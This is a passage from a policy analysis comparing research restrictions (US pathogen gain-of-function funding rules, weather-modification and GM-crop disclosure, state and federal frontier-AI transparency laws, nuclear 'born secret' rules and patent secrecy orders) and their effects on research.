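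These projects lost their funding partly because of a disagreement within NIH over who should apply the definition. According to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the director's office asked the infectious disease institute for every project that could qualify. Staff there identified the projects, then shortened the list to those they considered dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, gives a compatible account in which Memoli overruled experts who had judged nearly a dozen TB studies safe. NIH's defense is that the pause was meant to cover possible cases as well as confirmed ones, which is reasonable for a pause of a few weeks but much less convincing after more than a year.

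### How funding conditions reach research the government does not fund

The 2001 stem cell rule let a university run a privately funded laboratory beside its federally funded one, provided it kept the two apart. That separation is less useful under the 2026 pathogen policy, because several of the policy's duties apply to the whole institution. Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions. It must also report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function work it does with other money.

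The penalties are large compared with the cost of a single project. A scientist or institution that breaks the oversight, tracking or reporting rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. New awards must also include a clause confirming that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Under that law, an institution that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain a grant can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower can bring the case.

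| Who does the research | What the 2026 policy requires | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists using federal money | No dangerous gain-of-function research; review of potential cases | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |
| Federally funded institutions using other money | Screening and a yearly report, but no prohibition | The same, for failing to track or report the work |
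| Institutions with no federal money | Nothing binding; encouragement to adopt similar oversight | Possible difficulty getting federal money later |

A university may therefore host a dangerous experiment that a foundation pays for, as long as the university reports it. The policy only "strongly encourages" the university to prevent such work. In practice, few administrators are likely to risk an argument with their main funder over one project, so the condition is stronger than its wording suggests.

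As a condition of its grants, NIH already requires entire institutions to follow its biosafety guidelines for genetic engineering, even in experiments it does not support. A separate draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would extend that system to laboratory research with natural disease agents and toxins. A Senate bill, the Dangerous Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act, would go further and deny all federal research grants to any institution that conducts dangerous gain-of-function research. Though written as a funding limit, it would come close to a ban for universities.

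Funding limits have little effect on a company that neither has nor wants federal grants. In 2023, the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Private laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which can fine violators, but no general federal law covers other privately funded gain-of-function work. The 2026 policy opens by stating that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance", but its first footnote acknowledges that stopping such work at every American institution requires "additional statutory action".

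Supporters of stricter rules had already identified this gap in the 2024 policy. In a New York Times opinion article described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, several praised the policy but urged Congress to apply it to all research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, whoever pays. The compromise on embryo research, by contrast, left private work alone. The argument for restricting pathogen research is that an escaped virus could do great harm, and that harm is the same whether a federal agency or a company paid for the experiment.

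### Objections and the government's case

Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, has made the main public case for the policy. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) argues that dangerous gain-of-function research can endanger American lives and that the government had never explicitly prohibited funding for it. His best argument, made in a Wall Street Journal article the same day, is that funding agencies would no longer judge their own work. Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed projects that its own agency, NIH, wanted to fund. The new body separates review from funding, although the agencies still appoint it and make the final decision after receiving its advice.

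The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects mainly to the breadth of the prohibition. It warned that ending several of the listed kinds of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead. He welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards. The society had also opposed the earlier suspensions. In a letter to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations, ASM (2025) argued that the suspensions would hold back treatments and diagnostic tests.

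Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general. She also objects that scientists often can't predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy partly allows for this by defining "potential" as a likelihood that experts would consider more than trivial and excluding results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. But scientists can also face the five-year penalty if they fail to recognize and report dangerous results that nobody anticipated, so a cautious scientist might well choose another topic.

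Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, has long campaigned for tighter control of this research, so his reservations are harder to dismiss as a defence of his own field. He gave the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he worked at the time. He told *Science* that implementation of the 2026 policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

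The policy's text supports his view. Its summary table allows agencies to fund potential dangerous gain-of-function research after a review confirms that it isn't the prohibited kind. Yet according to the definitions, the risk mitigation plan that scientists must submit for that review is not a plan for carrying out such research. The table suggests that a well-designed project could proceed, while the definitions suggest that scientists would have to redesign it until no meaningful risk remained. The policy also doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates prohibited work from potential cases. Agencies will have to settle both points in their guidance, so nobody can yet say how much research the policy will stop.

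### Implementation and legislation as of December 2026

No agency appears to have issued that guidance by 5 December 2026, though a notice from a smaller funder could have been missed. It isn't clear that the agencies are late, because the policy gives them 120 days in one passage (until 17 November) and 180 in another (until 16 January 2027). Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts from the policy's public release on 28 July instead of its date of 20 July, which adds about a week.

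The delay matters most to scientists whose work is already on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant recipients, requires flagged projects to wait until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review body exists. Forty projects were still suspended when Science reported on the policy, about half of them on TB, and NIH has since paused at least several more. The first suspensions were supposed to last about four months but have now lasted a year and a half, without a finding that the projects are dangerous.

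Congress has not made any of these arrangements permanent. The leading proposal, Republican senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act, would create a board within the executive branch that could block federal funding for high-risk life sciences research. The board's decisions would be binding, whereas agencies can reject the new review body's advice. A later president could not abolish the board by executive order, the way Trump abolished the 2024 policy. But the bill applies only to federal funding, so it would not provide the law on private research that the 2026 policy calls for.

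The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill 11–2 on 30 July 2025. Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim, both Democrats, voted against it, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. An earlier version passed the committee 8–1 in the previous Congress but never reached the Senate floor, the Washington Examiner's *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee* (2025) reported. The new bill has also stalled. The legislative tracker Congress Docket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) lists no action after 17 September 2025, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

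## Rules that require researchers to disclose their work

For research without federal funding, the 2026 pathogen policy relies on yearly reports. Whether a disclosure requirement like this limits research depends largely on who receives the reports and what they can do with them.

A regulator can use a report to open an investigation, sue under another law or ask the legislature for more power. If the report is public, neighbours can protest, customers can leave and rivals can learn what a laboratory is working on. Scientists who expect these reactions may drop a project before anyone objects. Reporting also takes staff time, which is a greater burden for a small laboratory than for a large company.

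### Reporting without permission: weather modification

By the 1960s American farmers, power companies and ski resorts were paying pilots to seed clouds, usually with silver iodide, to bring more rain or snow. Neighbours blamed the pilots for droughts and floods, and the government had no complete record of their flights. Congress responded in December 1971 by passing a law that requires anyone who tries to change the weather in the United States to report it to the Commerce Department, where the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) collects the reports. NOAA's rules require a first report, giving the work's purpose, place and dates, at least ten days before it begins, and a final report afterwards. Deliberate violators can be fined up to $10,000.

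The law doesn't require anyone to get permission from NOAA, which keeps the reports and makes them public. It covers state and local governments but exempts the federal government, so it would not have exposed the most notorious seeding program of the period, in which the US military tried to wash out supply routes in Southeast Asia.

Nothing suggests that this law stopped much research. Federal spending on weather modification research fell from about $20 million a year in the late 1970s to under $500,000 two decades later, but the drop followed years of experiments that failed to show convincingly that cloud seeding worked. Commercial seeding continued, and several western states still pay for it.

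The law also covers attempts to cool the planet, because NOAA's definition of weather modification includes releasing particles to change how much sunlight reaches the Earth. It therefore already applied to Make Sunsets, a startup that launches balloons filled with sulfur dioxide. Yet in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency still had to write to the company to demand details of its launches, and it called the company unregulated. In July 2025 people online blamed a deadly Texas flood on a cloud-seeding flight that the company Rainmaker had made two days earlier, though meteorologists rejected the idea. Half a century of public reports had not prevented such suspicion, and some states have since moved from requiring reports to imposing bans.

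### Published trial sites: genetically modified crops in Europe

European rules on genetically modified (GM) crops had a much stronger effect, because they made the locations of experiments public. Since 1990, European law has prevented scientists and companies from keeping the location of an outdoor GM trial confidential. A 2001 directive also required each member state to keep a public register of trial sites. Pierre Azelvandre brought a case to find out where trials had taken place in the Alsatian village of Sausheim, and in 2009 the European Court of Justice ruled that governments could not withhold a location even if they feared public disorder.

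Germany put its register of GM plantings online in 2005. Anyone could look up the plot of land, its size and the plant's modified traits, but not the farmer's name. Scientists had to register a trial at least three working days before planting, and farmers growing an approved GM crop had to give three months' notice. The government that introduced the register wanted to help neighbours, beekeepers and organic farmers protect their own crops. The exact location is useful for this because pollen from a neighbouring field matters much more than pollen from another district.

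It is also useful to someone who wants to destroy the plants. Activists occupied a trial field of Nürtingen-Geislingen University in 2008, and the university gave up its trials. In July 2011, masked intruders threatened guards at two sites in eastern Germany, Gross Lüsewitz and Üplingen, and destroyed wheat and potatoes. Bernauer and colleagues calculated in *Government regulation and public opposition create high additional costs for field trials with GM crops in Switzerland* (2011) that every euro spent on research in a set of Swiss trials required another 78 cents for security.

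German universities and companies ran GM crop trials at dozens of sites in 2007 and at none in 2013. The wider European figures make it harder to blame Germany's online register of trial sites, because trials across the European Union fell sharply years before the register existed. They peaked at roughly 250 new notifications a year in the late 1990s. Lheureux and colleagues (2003), in *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe*, found that the number fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, when European governments had also stopped approving new GM crops. Of the companies that answered their survey, 61 percent had cancelled GM projects, and the reasons they gave were mostly unclear legal requirements and poor market prospects. Disclosure may still have contributed to the early decline, because anyone who asked could already get trial locations in the 1990s.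 British activists used published map references to find and cut down trial crops in 1999.

Commercial planting, which also had to be recorded in the German register, provides better evidence. Farmers planted about 340 hectares of MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, in 2005, the register's first year, then about 950 in 2006, 2,700 in 2007 and 3,200 in 2008. The area fell to zero after the government banned the crop in April 2009. Publication alone therefore did not deter farmers who wanted the product.

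German liability law did not deter them either, though it looks severe. Under the same 2005 reform, a grower whose GM pollen made a neighbour's harvest unsaleable had to pay even after following every rule. If several growers could have been the source, each was liable for the whole loss. Germany's constitutional court upheld both the register and the liability rules in 2010. But these rules were harsher for experiments than for MON 810. European regulators had approved the maize, so a neighbour could still sell a crop containing a little of it, with a label if it was above a threshold. Experimental plants had no approval, so any trace of them could make a harvest illegal to sell.

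Weak demand was probably the main reason companies left. BASF, the German chemical group, moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012 and stopped developing crops solely for European farmers, saying that too many consumers, farmers and politicians rejected the technology. A company has little reason to guard a field for a product it can't sell. University scientists didn't need a market, so the broken fences, the guards and the liability mattered more to them. The register therefore probably affected public research most, although it was aimed mainly at agribusiness. Switzerland, which also makes trial sites public, has kept some of this research going since 2014 by paying for a fenced and guarded field near Zurich.

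### What AI developers have to disclose

Most disclosure rules for AI apply to models above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take nearly 8,000 years to reach it, while 100,000 such chips working together would need about a month. Training compute is a crude measure, because a better training method can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. But developers know the figure before they finish training, and they may not discover what a model can do until later.

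The first American disclosure rule for AI required companies to report to the government but not to the public. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security measures and the results of tests in which staff tried to make the model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

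The European Union set its disclosure requirements in legislation, the AI Act of 2024. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation for regulators. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

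California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and notify the state's emergency services office within 15 days of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but requires notice within 72 hours.

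| Rule | Compute threshold | What the regulator receives | What the public receives | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, security measures, test results | Nothing | $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | Documentation on request; serious incidents | Summary of training content | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
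| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Incidents within 15 days; risks from the developer's internal use | Safety framework; a report on each model | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Incidents within 72 hours; ownership details | Safety framework; a report on each model | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 2027 |

The maximum European fine is far larger than the American ones: 3 percent of worldwide sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Enforcement began too recently to show how readily regulators will use such powers, and the 2023 order was revoked before anyone could test its penalties.

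SB 53 restrains developers more than a reporting duty alone would, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. The state can fine the company for breaking a commitment in that framework, even though the law lets the company choose the wording. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer. A developer that promises to hold back any model that reaches a specified level of danger in testing is bound by that promise, while one that promises only to "consider" the results has much more freedom to release the model.

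None of these laws makes public anything as useful to an opponent as a German plot number. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they post, and California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Public pressure on AI companies will therefore depend on summaries the companies write themselves and on what employees reveal. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which could matter more than the required documents because employees can tell the state what a company's framework left out.

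### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California offers an unusually direct test of which AI restrictions can become law, because the same senator wrote two bills and the same governor decided on both. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
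|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
| Duty of care | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year | Dropped |
| Data centers | Had to check the identity of customers buying large amounts of computing | Dropped |
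| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047's penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The provisions that survived were mostly about disclosure: the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

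Several companies viewed SB 53 more favorably than SB 1047. Anthropic had asked for amendments to SB 1047 and then said only that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53 outright. Meta opposed SB 1047 and welcomed SB 53 after Newsom had signed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and didn't endorse SB 53, instead asking Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European commitments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the main technology trade groups disliked both bills.

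When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection doesn't explain why he later signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and reserves most of its duties for the richest companies. SB 53 changed the duties themselves. Newsom also had political cover in 2025 that he lacked in 2024, because an expert group he appointed after the veto had recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. One of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

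The comparison can't isolate the effect of choosing disclosure, because other circumstances also favored SB 53. The federal reporting order was gone by 2025, which strengthened the case for a state law. Most leading developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and those selling in Europe faced similar duties there, so SB 53 required little more of them. The bill probably passed both because it relied on disclosure and because it mostly required companies to continue what they were doing.

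New York's experience supports the first explanation somewhat. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the text close to California's.

But some states have since gone beyond disclosure. Illinois has enacted SB 315, the country's first law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier developers, as the Massachusetts congresswoman Lori Trahan points out (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Audits were among the duties that Wiener had given up. Trahan adds that California will soon certify independent evaluators. The American weather law, by contrast, has required only reporting for 55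 years. AI rules have probably expanded because disclosure has organized supporters who treat each law as a first step and who keep gaining new arguments as the technology develops.

### The attempts to override state laws

Companies that dislike these state laws can also try to persuade the federal government to override them. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of President Trump's main budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. This moratorium did not restrict research.

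The Senate version would have denied new federal broadband funding to states that kept enforcing AI laws. Its sponsors at one point offered to shorten it from ten years to five, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state and federal proposals. That compromise failed, and on 1 July the Senate removed the whole provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the provision's chief advocate, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Still, the proposal was unpopular, ending with one vote even though the president's party controlled the Senate. Many Republicans come from states with AI laws of their own, or want to be able to pass laws on children's safety.

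Supporters tried again that November, when Republicans were circulating new preemption language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The White House wanted it in the yearly defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but that attempt also failed.

Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband money left over after networks are built. This funding limit targets legislatures rather than laboratories. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC),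 a civil liberties group, made that objection within days.

The administration followed the order in March 2026 with a legislative proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that laws such as Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, and no court has endorsed the commission's theory. Meanwhile, states passed more AI laws. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) said that states were increasingly doing what the president had warned them against.

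Colorado is the exception. Its 2024 law mainly covered companies that use AI to make important decisions about people, such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as based on notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. Polis had disliked the original law since signing it, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the change. But Colorado still retreated to disclosure rules, much as California and New York had done.

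### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempts at a federal statute have offered a national disclosure law in exchange for preempting state laws. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in early June 2026. It borrowed heavily from the state laws, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the Commerce Department of incidents within 15 days. It also required large developers to hire a licensed outside organization to check whether they were complying and whether their safety measures were adequate. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

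In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. Laws about how people use or sell a finished product would have stayed in force. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium but points out that development and use are hard to separate. For example, a state law on what a chatbot may say to children looks like a rule on use, but if a company could comply only by retraining the model, it could argue that the law regulates development.

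The draft would also have reduced one form of disclosure. Trahan's office said it would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, calling preemption a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Within a week, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting the draft.

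On 23 July Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. It leaves out the draft's provisions on layoffs and free speech and concentrates on catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
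- A large developer, with at least $1 billion of AI development spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, must in addition keep a licensed outside organization permanently engaged to judge whether its safety measures are adequate.

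Counting spending as well as revenue changes which companies face the heavier duties. Suppose a startup has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million. It would be a large developer under the federal FRONTIER Act but falls well short of California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI over three years would meet California's threshold but not the federal one. The federal test seems better, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model long before it has many customers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsors the bill, defended this approach in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, saying it reaches only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups the paperwork.

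One provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) works against that purpose. It lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The department must consider advances in efficiency when it sets the thresholds, but those advances reduce the computation needed to build a model of a given ability, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model became possible at 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

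Parts of the bill go beyond disclosure, most obviously the power to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The audit is also a stronger requirement than a report, because the auditor must see unedited records and compare them with the company's public claims.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in incident reporting, outside auditing and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, even though the word "new" might suggest that existing laws are safe. State laws on minors, government purchasing and companies that use AI but don't develop it would remain.

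LegiScan's bill tracker, *US HB9925* (2026), showed in early September that the House had referred the bill to two committees and taken no further action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills approved in committee that summer had reached the House floor. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that month that Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would also override state laws and would let the government block unsafe models.

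The November midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, which changed the terms of the trade. In an outline published on 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws and leaving stronger ones in force. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Comparing whole laws would be harder. New York's law has a shorter deadline than California's but, unlike Illinois's, requires no audit, so someone would have to decide whether to judge it provision by provision or as a whole. Trahan is also adding evaluators stationed inside the largest companies and a duty to report near misses.

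A federal floor would keep the state laws that Democrats want to protect, but it would deny the industry most of what it hoped to get, because companies wanted a federal law chiefly to avoid obeying several different state ones. Under a floor, they would have to follow the federal rules and any stricter state rules. That would make it harder to win the Republican votes the bill would need. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that AI legislation will have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

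As of 5 December 2026, Congress has enacted neither proposal. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January. The campaign for preemption has so far led to an executive order, some lawsuits and a rewritten law in Colorado. It was meant to stop state disclosure rules for frontier AI, but the number of states with such rules has grown from one to three.

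## Rules that forbid researchers to publish

Secrecy rules have to work before publication. A company that misses a reporting deadline can still file the report, but nobody can take back a published result. The government therefore has to learn of the result in time, and it needs authority over everyone who might publish it.

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research secret before governments did. In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results on fission, fearing that Germany would use them to build a bomb, but a French team published anyway. The next year American physicists had more success, withholding papers that included a measurement showing that graphite would work well for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it, according to a history quoted in *Governing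 AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible restrictions on AI.

### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement gave the government permanent control of a category of information called Restricted Data. This category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. For most other secrets, an official has to decide to classify the information, and the government has to own, produce or control it. Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment anyone creates it until the government releases it.

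If a physicist with no government money or security clearance works out a new way to trigger a hydrogen bomb, the calculation is Restricted Data under US law as soon as it exists. The physicist therefore may not send it to a journal or show it to an uncleared colleague. If the Energy Department learns that publication is near, the attorney general can ask a federal court to stop it. Publishing with reason to believe that the information will harm the United States or help a foreign country is punishable by up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the physicist intended to cause either result.

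The government has rarely used these powers against private researchers, but in 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed. Prosecutions are also rare, partly because a public trial can reveal more secrets. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data, but prosecutors charged him with espionage rather than with violating the Atomic Energy Act.

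### Secrecy orders on patents

The second American system covers every technology but reaches only people who apply for a patent. An applicant normally has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the Patent Office then publishes the explanation. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government interrupt that process:

1. Patent Office staff compare each application with a list of sensitive technologies.
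2. They show applications that might be sensitive to the defense agencies.
3. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must order the invention kept secret.
4. The order forbids the inventor, and anyone else who knows of the invention, to disclose it. It also suspends the grant of the patent.
5. The order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely.

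The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* gives the commissioner no discretion at the third step. Inventors also need permission to apply for a foreign patent during the first six months after filing in the United States, so they can't avoid a secrecy order by quickly filing abroad. Anyone who deliberately breaks an order can go to prison for up to two years.

Inventors get little warning, because the list of sensitive technologies is itself classified. The 1971 edition, since released, included solar generators and inflatable boats (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). An inventor can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. If the inventor and the agency can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.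 A congressional committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

Courts have seldom had a chance to rule on whether secrecy orders violate free speech. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple who had designed a defense against heat-seeking missiles, sued in 2014 after years under two such orders. The government lifted the orders and paid the couple $63,000 before the court could rule on that question.

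The Patent Office's own figures, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces, show the number of orders rising:

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year's end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

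*Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's talk from February 2026, gives the latest available count of secrecy orders, with 6,543 in force in fiscal 2025, including 18 new ones on private inventors. None of the 356 new orders in 2024 were on private inventors, so the jump that year was not a crackdown on them. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356, and 145 were of the mildest type, which mainly controls exports.

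Nestor argues that the system has also become easier to avoid. Since 2013, American patent law has been more generous to inventors who reveal an invention first and apply for a patent within a year, so a secrecy order can arrive after the invention is already public. This gap matters in AI, where researchers often post a paper online as soon as they finish it and may never apply for a patent.

### What wartime secrecy did to later invention

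The best evidence on the harm done by these secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office issued about 11,200 of them. On 30 November 1945, it lifted nearly all the orders still in force. About one patent application in 25 became secret during the war, compared with about one in 5,000 from 2005 to 2015.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used the wartime program to measure how secrecy affected later inventors. Officials picked out the important inventions to keep secret, and those patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations from later patents as others of the same type and year. Simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would therefore be misleading.

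Gross therefore compared patents that had been kept secret for different lengths of time. Because the government lifted most secrecy orders at the same time, an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret much longer than one from 1945. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, but caused no measurable delay for those filed in 1945. If the two groups were otherwise alike, any difference in their later citations should reflect the time spent in secret.

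Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 percent more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a technology think tank's summary of an earlier version of the study. Gross attributes the gap to follow-on inventions that were never made, because engineers could not build on the secret work during the war and later inventors did not fully make up for the loss.

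The comparison depends on officials having applied the same standard throughout the war. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, so they may have become less selective. But that would have made the later secret patents less important on average, so the comparison should understate the effect of secrecy rather than exaggerate it.

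Secrecy also changed what companies worked on. Firms that received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government research contracts. Gross thinks research fell, because large firms would have reacted more strongly if the orders had only discouraged patenting. Some firms may still have kept inventing without applying for patents.

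Du Pont's product catalogs suggest that secrecy also kept goods off the market. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogs, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

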